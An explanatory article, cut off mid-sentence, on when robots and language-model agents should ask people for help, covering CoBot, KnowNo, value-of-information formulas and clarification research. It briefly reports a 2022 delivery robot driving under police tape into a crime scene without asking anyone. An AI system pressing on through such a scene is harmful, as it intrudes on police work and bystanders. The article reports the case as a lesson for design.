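# When robots and AI agents should ask people for help

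## What it means for an agent to ask people for help

CoBot-2 is a wheeled office robot that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built to run errands. It carries printouts and post in a basket, delivers spoken messages and leads visitors from the lift to an office. It has no arms, so it cannot press a lift button. When an errand takes it to another floor, it drives to the lift hall and asks whoever is there to press the button. It then asks which of the two lifts is going its way, shows the choices on a touch screen and, before it starts to move, says "Please hold the elevator door." Once inside, it asks the person to press the button for its floor and to tell it when the lift gets there. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe this routine in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*. In a two-week trial, 66 of the robot's 140 errands involved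 it.

Robots and software systems often lack an ability or a fact that a person could supply in seconds. An agent is a robot or software system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, and a helper is any person it asks for help, whether or not that person agrees to help. Designing an agent that asks well means deciding when it should stop and ask, whom it should ask, and how far it should rely on the answer.

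The lift ride calls for two kinds of help. Pressing the button and holding the door are physical help, in which someone acts for the agent. Telling the robot which lift to take, or that it has reached the seventh floor, is informational help, in which someone gives the agent a fact, preference or direction it lacks. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) makes a similar distinction between a person who acts for the robot and a person who makes the robot better able to act for itself, for instance by telling it where it is.

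Physical and informational help go wrong in different ways. If nobody presses the lift button, the robot stays in the hall. If someone names the wrong floor, the robot drives out in the wrong place and detects the error only when its sensor picks up a ceiling marker outside the lift. It then plans a new route, which begins with asking for the lift again. An agent that accepts information from people therefore needs a way to check it, or its designers must accept that it will sometimes act on a mistake.

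### Help, permission and control

Some of the questions an agent asks people are not requests for help. After CoBot-2 delivers a spoken message, it asks, "Would you like me to repeat myself, or can I leave?" The robot is able to leave but lacks someone's consent, so the second half of the question is a request for permission. The difference matters when nobody answers. If no one presses the button that confirms the end of an errand, CoBot-2 marks the errand as complete and goes on to the next one. When no one responds to its request for help at the lift, it is stuck, because it needs a person to press the lift button.

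Handing over control is a larger step, in which a person takes over the task. MIT Technology Review's *Next Generation Robot Needs Your Help* gives the example of Tug, a hospital delivery robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon. When Tug gets stuck, it contacts the company's support staff, and one of them pilots it remotely to its destination. When someone presses a lift button for CoBot-2, by contrast, the robot stays in charge of the errand, works out the next step and drives itself. Rosenthal and colleagues used this point to distinguish their design, in which neither side directs the other, from "sliding autonomy", in which control moves back and forth between a robot and its operator, and from "collaborative control", in which a robot consults a person as it works.

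The boundary between asking for help and being controlled remotely is less firm in a working system. CoBot-2 waits up to five minutes for help and then emails the research group if none comes. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that the developers could inspect a robot over the web and send it commands. So a robot could start by asking a passer-by for a small favour and, if nobody came, end up under remote command.

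### Users, supervisors and bystanders

The user is the person who set the task and benefits from it. CoBot-2 asks its users for help at the start and end of an errand, when someone has to put an object in the basket or take it out, and its designers expected users to cooperate because they would want the errand to succeed. A paid supervisor, such as a member of Aethon's support staff, helps because it is part of the job. A bystander happens to be near the agent and has no stake in its task. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of robots in city streets, calls people who had no prior intention of dealing with the robot "incidentally copresent persons".

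Supervisors seem an obvious choice because they have agreed to help and know the machine, but *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes three drawbacks of relying on them. Monitoring takes expensive hours, the robot's performance comes to depend on the supervisor's skills, and the supervisor may be elsewhere when an obstacle blocks the robot's path and people who could move it are walking past. These are good reasons to ask bystanders, but they all reflect the operator's point of view.

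Suppose a robot delivering a parcel needs someone to hold a lift door for twenty seconds. A user who holds it gets their parcel and can judge whether it was worth the time. A supervisor is paid for the time. A bystander gives up the time so that somebody else's parcel arrives. A planning program that scores only whether the errand succeeds will treat these three cases alike and send the robot to whoever is nearest, unless its designers add a separate penalty for using a bystander's time.

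For the same reason, users' tolerance of requests is weak evidence of how anyone else will respond. Rosenthal and colleagues had five first-time visitors follow a CoBot through four meetings, during which the robot guided them, fetched drinks and asked for help when it was unsure of its position. Four of the five felt that it asked too often, yet four said they would use it again. They were weighing the questions against a service they had just received, but a passer-by receives no such service. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) distinguishes public spaces from teams on the grounds that bystanders and robots don't share a goal. According to its review of earlier work, people's willingness to help depends on what they are doing, whether the robot looks legitimate or risky, and how far they trust it and think it competent.

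### Symbiotic autonomy

To make the exchange fairer and the robot more useful, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso proposed symbiotic autonomy, a design in which a robot keeps track of its own limits and plans to ask people, other robots or the web for help with them. Their first example was a robot that accompanies a visitor through a day of meetings, performing tasks for the visitor and getting help in return. The robot can plan a route and has the visitor's schedule, but it cannot open doors and is sometimes unsure where it is. The visitor does not know the building but can open a door, pick up a cup of coffee or read a door label.

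In the formal version, each physical action has a probability *p* of success. For opening a door, *p* is zero, so the robot must always ask. For driving to a room, *p* lies between zero and one and changes with how sure the robot is of its position. When *p* falls below a set threshold, the robot asks a person nearby instead of ending the task, uses the reply to update its record of the situation, and carries on with the plan. Each question the visitor answers also carries a penalty, as do arriving late and waiting too long for a drink, so that a planner could choose the course of action that burdens the visitor least. The robot did not yet use these penalties in the navigation tests.

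Veloso (2013), in *Planning for Symbiotic Robot Autonomy*, sorted the limits into what robots cannot do, what they do not know and what they do not find:

- Limits of action come from the body. A CoBot has a basket and no hands.
- Limits of knowledge concern what to do next, or facts about the building and its occupants that nobody has entered.
- Limits of perception concern what the sensors fail to pick out, such as which lift has arrived or where in a long corridor the robot is standing.

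Some of these limits are temporary. The CoBot team trained a program to read the illuminated floor number inside the lift through the robot's camera, so the robot needs to ask which floor it is on only when the reading fails. Rosenthal and colleagues did not expect such improvements to remove every need for help, since a robot without arms cannot lift a cup of coffee however much it learns.

The designers could foresee many of the gaps, so they could plan for them. In a 2015 conference paper, reprinted in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), the team treats asking as a basic step that a planner can insert into a route, just as it inserts a drive down a corridor. The planner also has to allow for the ways the step can fail. If nobody helps, the robot can write to its developers or look for someone in a nearby office. If somebody gives the wrong help, the robot replans once it recognises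 that it is in the wrong place.

### The CoBots in daily use

The project began in 2009 with a single robot that estimated its position from the strength of the building's WiFi signals. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) recall in *CoBots* that they expected it to get lost occasionally whatever they did, so they had it ask people for help from early on. In 2011 they opened a website for booking errands and added the lift routine. On 23 September that year they released CoBot-2 to everyone in the Gates Hillman Center, the university's computer science building. Its first three hours were completely booked, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*. Two more robots followed in 2012.

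According to Biswas and Veloso's logs, the four CoBots drove 1,006.1 km in 1,279.5 hours of operation between 17 May 2011 and 18 November 2014. In the university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's CoBot Robots Reach 1,000-Kilometer Milestone of Autonomous Operation*, Spice (2014) counted three robots; the logs list a fourth that covered only 36.6 km. By January 2017, Veloso put the total above 1,200 km. These distances are strong evidence about navigation, which the team set out to test, but provide little evidence about how readily people helped.

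The two-week trial of CoBot-2 is more informative on that point. The robot was available for two hours each weekday on four floors, and over a hundred occupants registered to use it. Its 140 errands took 9 hours and 13 minutes:

| How CoBot-2 spent the time | Duration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min |
| Waiting for someone to move out of its path | 36 min |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min |
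| Waiting for users to help complete the errand | 1 h 18 min |

The robot spent about a quarter of its working time waiting for help. On errands that changed floors, it waited at the lift for just under a minute on average, and it rarely had to email the researchers. Some of the people who helped at the lift had never booked an errand. Veloso and colleagues read this as support for their model, in which people help so that the robot will be free and able to do things for them later.

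That may be right, but waiting times cannot show why people helped. Most of the helpers were going to take the lift anyway, so the favour took little effort, and in the first days some occupants followed the robot around to see how it worked. The helpers were also not entirely bystanders, since anyone in the building could book the robot the next week. A pedestrian who frees a delivery robot from a kerb has no such prospect. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) sent a robot to ask people for directions in university buildings, and many refused.

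### The four stages of a request

Liang and colleagues also break a request for help into steps, combining a theory of how children learn to ask questions with a checklist for robots that need assistance. The agent first notices that it needs help, then chooses whom to ask, when and where. Next it words and delivers the request. Finally, it uses the reply, which can mean acting on the answer, checking it or asking again.

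The first stage, noticing the need for help, is trivial for CoBot-2 at the lift, because its designers marked the lift in advance as a place where it must stop and ask. Many needs are harder to foresee. In September 2022 a delivery robot hesitated at a line of police tape and then drove under it into a crime scene, in front of confused onlookers. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* cites the case as an example of what can happen when a robot lacks support from people. Anyone on the pavement could have told the robot to stop, but it never asked. At the second stage, CoBot-2 favours people already waiting for the lift, because helping is least trouble for them. The third stage depends on how much the listener knows, since someone who has never met the robot has to learn from one or two sentences which button to press. If the lift goes to the wrong floor, that becomes apparent at the fourth stage.

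The psychological half of the scheme comes from *Question-asking in childhood* (Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues, 2018), which divides question-asking into four components: initiation, formulation, expression, and response evaluation with follow-up. Liang and colleagues match formulation to choosing whom to ask and expression to wording the question. The 2018 paper nearly reverses these, with formulation covering what to ask and how to phrase it, and expression covering whether to voice the question and to whom. The discrepancy does little harm, because Ronfard and colleagues do not claim that the components come in a fixed order and expect each to shape the others. For example, a child may put little effort into a precise question when a friendly adult is close by and asking again is easy, but has reason to prepare carefully when allowed only one question to an expert. A robot that stops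 a hurrying stranger has much the same reason to prepare its question.

In their account, people who notice a gap in their knowledge also decide whether to ask about it. They weigh how much the answer matters, whether someone reliable is available, whether the setting allows the question, and whether finding out for themselves would be quicker.

Language-model agents, which are programs built around a text-generating model that can read files, run commands and search the web, go through the same stages with a user at a keyboard. Such an agent might be told to "clean up the customer list" and find two lists. It has to notice that the instruction doesn't settle which one, decide whether to ask now or after reading further, ask the user a clarifying question about what the task requires, and change its plan to fit the answer. The help it needs is mostly informational, and the person it asks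 is usually the one who will benefit. This makes it much easier to choose whom to ask, but timing is harder because the user may have given the agent the job in order to do something else.

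## How an agent recognises that it needs help

Limits known in advance are the easiest to handle. CoBot-2, for example, has no arms and cannot press a lift button. The agent doesn't have to estimate anything, because it simply asks for help whenever its plan contains an action it cannot perform. The same approach works for a robot that enters a building without a map, or a software agent without the password to an account. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute describes the CoBots as "aware of their perceptual, physical, and reasoning limitations". A CoBot's awareness that it has no arms is an entry in its planning program. Such entries are easy to add and reliable, but they cover only the limits that somebody foresaw.

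### Limits that appear during a task

Other needs depend on conditions that can change during the day, such as whether a corridor door is open. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) gives detecting a closed door as one way for a robot to identify that it needs help. An agent detects this kind of failure by comparing what it expected with what it observes. For example, a robot's wheels may have turned without moving it, or a command may have returned an error message. This works well when a failed attempt has minor consequences, as when a robot loses only a few seconds by finding a door shut.

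Asking for help only after a failure works badly when the mistake does its damage first, or when nothing appears to fail. The delivery robot that drove under police tape in 2022 did not get stuck, so a detector for blocked paths would not have prompted it to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can lift either bowl, but if it picks the metal one, the first sign of trouble may be a fire.

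A robot has to estimate its uncertainty before it acts. It can ask for help whenever its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, but this works only if the estimate is roughly right, and language models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. To address this, Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind developed KnowNo, which uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to check the model's scores against past cases and set the threshold accordingly.

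### How KnowNo decides when to ask

In KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's next action in four steps:

1. The model receives a text description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias in scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
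3. The program discards every option whose score is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one, or supplies the missing action if the answer is E. If the right option is not among them, the person stops the robot.

The threshold comes from *N* past cases in which people have marked the correct action. For each case, the program takes the score *f* that the model gave to the correct action and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the model thought the correct action unlikely. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, and the program calculates:

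q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N results

C(x) = every action y for which f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q

The half-brackets mean "round up", and C(x), the prediction set, contains the actions that survive in situation x.

Suppose the correct action scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.10 in nine past cases. The program subtracts each score from 1. The designer accepts an error rate of 20%, so the program takes the eighth smallest result, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That result is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the program keeps any action that scores at least 0.35. If the plastic bowl now scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, the program keeps both and the robot asks which one to use. If they score 0.70 and 0.15, it keeps only the plastic bowl and the robot goes ahead. If the designer lowers the error rate to 10%, the program takes the ninth result, 0.90, and the threshold drops to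 0.10. The program then keeps the metal bowl in the second situation too, so the robot asks more often under the stricter target.

The method comes with a coverage guarantee:

P(the correct action is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

This works because a new case from the same source as the nine old ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten results are ranked. In eight of those places its result is no larger than q, so the correct action is kept at least 80% of the time. As long as the person picks correctly, the robot chooses the right action at least 80% of the time. Strictly, this is an average over all the sets of past cases the designer might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted ε so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score in each sequence so that the guarantee would cover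 the whole task.

The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are inaccurate, but the robot then asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of content, KnowNo still chose correct plans in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%. However, it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with PaLM-2L.

Even with the better model, the robot often asked for help. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that it knew only in part. Using KnowNo with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It needed help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined probability reaches a set level, the robot needed help at 72% of steps for about the same success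 rate. Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the robot could need help much less often in ordinary use.

### What breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen may meet unfamiliar objects and habits in a family home. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a robot can lose more coverage the more its errors in use differ from those in its calibration data. A change of setting does little harm if the pattern of errors stays the same.

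Changing the robot can have the same effect as changing the kitchen. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not alter their joint probability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a new control policy can change the distribution of future scores and so invalidate the guarantee. The old threshold may therefore no longer be safe after a software update.

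KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text description lists the right objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last two assumptions did not always hold in Ren and colleagues' kitchen test. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, below the 85% target.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If microwave tasks are rare, a robot could get most of them wrong and still meet an 85% target. A designer who cares about a particular kind of accident would need to calibrate separately on the cases where it could happen.

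### Successors to KnowNo

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions and to cover what happens after the robot has chosen a plan. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes training the language model further so that fewer options remain and the robot asks for help less often. *CPNav* (2026) applies prediction sets to the movements of a robot searching an unfamiliar place for an object.

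Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. Their system draws ten possible movements from the robot's control program, predicts how each would turn out and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each description matches the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". What the robot does next depends on which options survive:

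| Options that survive | Likely problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | None | Carries it out |
| Several options | The instruction is ambiguous | Asks the user a question |
| Only "none of the above" | The robot lacks the skill | Asks a person to steer the arm, then trains on the correction |

Ambiguity is easy to miss when all the candidate movements look alike. Yuan and colleagues use the instruction to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole". If all ten candidate movements use the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve them and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. They had the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then score the movements under each one. Simply telling the model to reason step by step often caused the opposite problem, and the robot asked for clarification in nearly every case.

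With the new method, a person intervened in 6% of the steps when the robot had to place a cup in one of two bins. This compares with 10% when a person watched throughout and chose when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. The comparison probably favours the new method, because Yuan and colleagues counted a whole question and answer as one step of intervention. Even so, separating the two problems means that a person has to take over the arm only when answering a question would not be enough.

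*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcomes of whole tasks to calibrate when a robot asks for help. The robot is controlled by a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A small added program estimates how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran complete tasks at each candidate value and counted the failures. They kept the values for which a statistical test ruled out too high a failure rate, then chose the one with the fewest requests for help. Unlike KnowNo's calibration, this one counts a fumbled grasp as a failure.

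In simulated tasks with one of the three models Liu and colleagues tested, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. When the robot asked equally often but at random moments, success reached only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. The robot still asked at 49% of its decision points. The "expert" that answered was another trained program, and few people would agree to direct a robot arm that often. The robot asked less often as Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to its stored examples. They recalibrated the threshold after every update because the added examples changed the robot's behaviour.

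### Unclear requests and difficult actions

Language-model agents that shop, book or write code face a similar problem, since they cannot tell from a single confidence score what kind of help they need. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may have low confidence because hundreds of shirts look alike, or because the user never mentioned a size. It should search more carefully in the first case and ask the user in the second.

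Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate two things numerically at every step: their confidence that the next action will help, and their request uncertainty, which they must estimate before choosing the action. Request uncertainty is 0 if the user has specified everything relevant, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. The method uses only prompt instructions, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

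Matsnev tested the two-number method on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of them. For instance, one instruction became "Put a mug somewhere", with the place left out. If the agent asked about such a task, it received the original instruction and carried on. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of requests that were justified with the share of tasks with missing details on which the agent asked. Across five models, the two-number method scored higher than a single confidence score in every shopping comparison and in four of the five household comparisons.

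Results differed widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 reached an F1 of 0.76, up from 0.41 with a single score. GPT-5.1 rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and asked about roughly one in ten of the incomplete requests. It did much better on the household tasks, where it asked about nearly half of the incomplete requests and 94% of its questions were justified. A missing location is perhaps easier to notice than a missing colour. Some of the apparent misses may also have been reasonable guesses, since a real shopper who does not mention a colour may not have one in mind.

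The extra self-assessment may also reduce task success. Average success across all the tests was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with the two-number method. That difference could be due to chance, but on a set of simulated websites GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on every benchmark, so its stated confidence is not a reliable probability of success.

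### Asking the user or checking the facts

Matsnev's method has no separate way to handle facts that the agent could look up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this with an example from airline customer service, in which a customer wants a later flight. One agent sensibly asks what the customer prefers, but also asks for the ticket number, which it could find in the airline's records. The task stalls while the customer looks for the number. Another agent looks up the booking and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means. The successful agent asks the customer about the preference, then uses its tools to check which flights are available and whether the ticket allows the change.

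To automate this choice, Li and colleagues have a model propose several interpretations of what the user wants. Under each interpretation *k*, the model assigns probabilities *p*ₖ to the possible next actions. The method then uses entropy, *H*, which is zero when the model is certain of one action and rises as the probability spreads over more of them:

doubt about the goal = H(average of the pₖ) − average of H(pₖ)

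doubt about the facts = average of H(pₖ)

Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean later the same day or on another day. If the agent would certainly search today's flights under the first reading and tomorrow's under the second, its doubt about the goal is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and its doubt about the facts is zero. Only the customer can say which meaning is right. Now suppose the agent hasn't checked the fare rules, so under both readings it is evenly split between changing the ticket and refusing. Its doubt about the goal is then zero and its doubt about the facts is 0.69, so it should look up the rules.

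If its doubt about the goal exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. If not, but its doubt about the facts exceeds 0.20, it uses its tools to check them. Otherwise it acts. The agent considers the goal first because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user wants. These thresholds, like KnowNo's, are specific to one model. When Li and colleagues switched to another model, resetting the thresholds raised the success rate from 33.3% to 37.0%.

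They also examined 19,022 moments of uncertainty in simulated retail and airline conversations. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was in records, rules, calculations or the earlier conversation, and in only 10.9% did it have to come from the user. In 645 cases, the agent had asked the user for something it could have looked up. An agent in this setting that takes every doubt to the user will therefore usually be asking the wrong source. The proportions would differ for a robot in a corridor or an agent with few tools, because customer-service agents can search a well-stocked database.

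The full method completed 28.2% of the simulated tasks, compared with 17.4% for the same agent without it and 23.6% for the best earlier method. It also took fewer steps than either. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check facts completed 22.9%. Li and colleagues had also trained a small model to write the questions. When untrained models wrote them instead, success ranged from 22.5% to 28.8% depending on the model, which suggests that an agent needs to ask a useful question as well as choose the right source.

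### When to turn to a person

An agent should ask a person only for what it cannot find or do itself with reasonable effort. It should not ask for the ticket number, because it can search the records, but it can ask what the user meant by "later", since no database contains the answer. CoBot-2 is right to ask for help at the lift as long as it has no arm and no electronic link to the controls. In the microwave example, the robot should not need to ask whether metal is safe, but if there are two plastic bowls, it may have to ask which one the user meant.

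An agent may need help even when it could eventually find the answer itself, as when a robot could search every room on a floor for a missing parcel but someone at the nearest desk knows where it is. Li and colleagues' method avoids needless questions, but it makes about 30 calls to a language model at each decision, which is a lot of computing to spare a user one easy question. Whether to ask in such cases depends on the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it, and on how much the request would burden the person.

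## Weighing the value of help against its cost

An agent should ask for help if the expected gain exceeds the cost of its own delay plus the interruption cost to the person it asks. The expected gain has to allow for people who refuse and people who answer wrongly. For informational help, decision theory supplies a formula:

value of information = average, over the possible answers, of the expected value of the best action given that answer − expected value of the best action without an answer

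If *r* is the chance that the person answers, the agent should ask when:

r × value of information > cost of delay + interruption cost

For physical help, the gain is how much more the agent can achieve with the action done than without it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when in a long task an answer is most useful, traces the idea of putting a value on information to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to software that can act for a user, ask the user a question or do neither.

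### A robot at two doors

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel and is 70% sure which of two doors is the right one. A correct delivery is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 5. If the robot follows its best guess, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

A passer-by whose advice is right 90% of the time would raise this to:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

The advice is therefore worth 3. If only half of the people the robot asks give an answer, the expected gain from asking is 1.5. Stopping to ask delays the robot, a loss of 0.5, and takes the passer-by's time and attention, a loss of 1.5. The total loss of 2 is greater than the expected gain, so the robot should not ask. If its designers leave out the passer-by's loss, the robot will ask, because the gain of 1.5 is greater than the 0.5 lost to delay.

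Now suppose the parcel contains medicine and a wrong delivery costs 30. The robot can also take the parcel back undelivered, which is worth 0. Guessing is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so without advice the robot should take the parcel back. With advice, delivery is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Half of the people asked answer, so the expected gain from asking is 0.5 × 6 = 3. This is more than the total cost of 2, so the robot should ask.

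The robot is equally unsure about the door in both cases, so a rule like "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" would give the same decision both times. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise confidence thresholds for this reason, and because designers must retune them for each task. Their language-model agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came where questions required a lot of effort from the user.

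Advice is worth something only if it could change what the agent does. If passers-by were right just 70% of the time, one who pointed to the other door would leave the robot judging both doors equally likely to be right. It would have no reason to switch, so the advice would be worth nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test language-model agents. It values a hidden fact by the loss that can arise if the agent never learns it, and includes matched control tasks in which the fact doesn't change the best plan. The formula also limits how much a question can be worth. In the first version of the parcel example, a passer-by who always answered and was always right would add only 4.5, so a question that cost more than that would never be worth asking.

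### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Suppose the values are:

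| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing when the probability is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and open the calendar when it is above 78%.

If the user is busy and an unwanted question is worth only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to 45–71%. At 40% the program now does nothing, and at 75% it opens the calendar without asking. Lowering the value of an unwanted question can therefore lead an agent to take more chances as well as give up sooner. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

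Waiting for an answer does less harm when the agent has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes agents that have to choose a supplier without knowing the longest delivery time the buyer will accept. An agent can search a packet of documents for the limit, ask the buyer, or do work that doesn't depend on the limit. However, when several tasks need the same person's attention, a question about one can delay another.

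### Planning a route past people who can help

The doorway calculation assumes that somebody is there to ask. A robot planning a journey also has to consider whom it might meet on each route. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) added people to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning model for an agent that cannot directly see its state, such as its position in a building. The robot keeps a probability for each place it could be, updates these after every observation, and chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward.

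In their model, a person is a source of observations who can tell the robot where it is but not which way to go. Each person stays at a known location and has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of being asked λ:

P(no answer) = 1 − α

P(correct answer) = α × η

reward for asking = −λ if the person answers, 0 if not

The planner can then weigh a detour against a better chance of a correct answer. In the model, a robot can average several readings from a noisy sensor, but asking the same person again would only bring the same reply. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action available without help.

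Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey applied the model to a map of their own building with 60 locations, 37 of them offices, using figures from a separate study of how often the occupants were available. The planner chose a longer route that passed more people who were likely to be available. This was a calculation on a map, so it shows which route the planner chooses but not how many more errands a real robot would complete. Reaching the destination added 100 to the planner's score and each question subtracted 1, whoever answered it, so sparing someone a question raised the score very little.

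Designers will rarely know each person's availability and accuracy in advance, but the robot can learn them as it works. It sometimes tries random actions to gather information, and it recalculates its plan only when an estimate has changed by a statistically significant amount. In a small simulation with two people who were available 70% and 40% of the time, the robot estimated 67% and 41%. The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. A lost robot can't tell who failed to answer it, so it counts part of the failure against the person at each place where it might be, including people who always answer.

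The robot also earned less while it learned, with an average reward of 3.02, compared with 5.58 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start and 4.74 for one that always followed its current best plan and never experimented. Rosenthal and colleagues still preferred the learning robot, because the one that never experimented earned very little whenever it happened to start on the route with less help. Some of the experiments are requests to people, though, so the people whose habits the robot is learning bear part of the burden.

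### Scoring questions by what they reveal

A language-model agent can ask a user almost anything, so it needs some way to tell a useful question from a polite but empty one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a clarifying question by how much more probable the user's true goal looks to the model after the answer:

reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

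The average is over the word fragments in a written statement of the goal, so that the statement's length doesn't affect the score. If the typical probability per fragment rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the reward is ln(0.50 / 0.40), or about 0.22. If the model asks nothing, the probability stays the same and the reward is zero. A needless question can score below zero, because irrelevant text makes the goal harder to predict.

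Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solely to ask questions on behalf of another agent. They trained it on 500 simulated retail conversations. The simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned high rewards by asking vague ones.

They then paired the small model with five different agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model of 8 billion parameters, average success fell slightly to 23.0%, with 2.6 questions per task. The small model raised success by 5.4 percentage points on airline tasks, or fewer than three tasks out of 50, and by 1.4 points on retail tasks, or fewer than two out of 115, but average success improved for all five agents.

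The scoring method mattered more than the training. When Deng and colleagues rewarded the model for how probable the goal was after the answer, without subtracting how probable it was before, one agent's success fell to 12.8%, below the 15.4% it achieved without questions. The full reward, which includes the subtraction, raised success to 17.8%. In another experiment, they varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with none to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as more questions cluttered the conversation.

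Information gain doesn't account for the stakes. In the parcel example, the passer-by's advice removes the same amount of uncertainty (0.32 in natural-log units) whether a wrong delivery costs 5 or 30, but the robot should ask only when it costs 30. Information gain also leaves out the user's time. Deng and colleagues suggest that the main agent or a separate controller should decide whether the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. Calculating their reward during training also requires the user's true goal, which a simulation can supply but a real user often can't.

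### When a mistake cannot be undone

In the calculations so far, a good enough outcome elsewhere can offset a bad one. This makes little sense for a surgical robot, which cannot learn by trying every incision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examined how much help an agent needs if some of its mistakes are irreparable.

In their model, an agent faces *T* situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding one. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

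regret = mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's overall chance

Plaut and colleagues wanted the regret to approach zero as *T* grows, with the agent asking in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. They made these assumptions:

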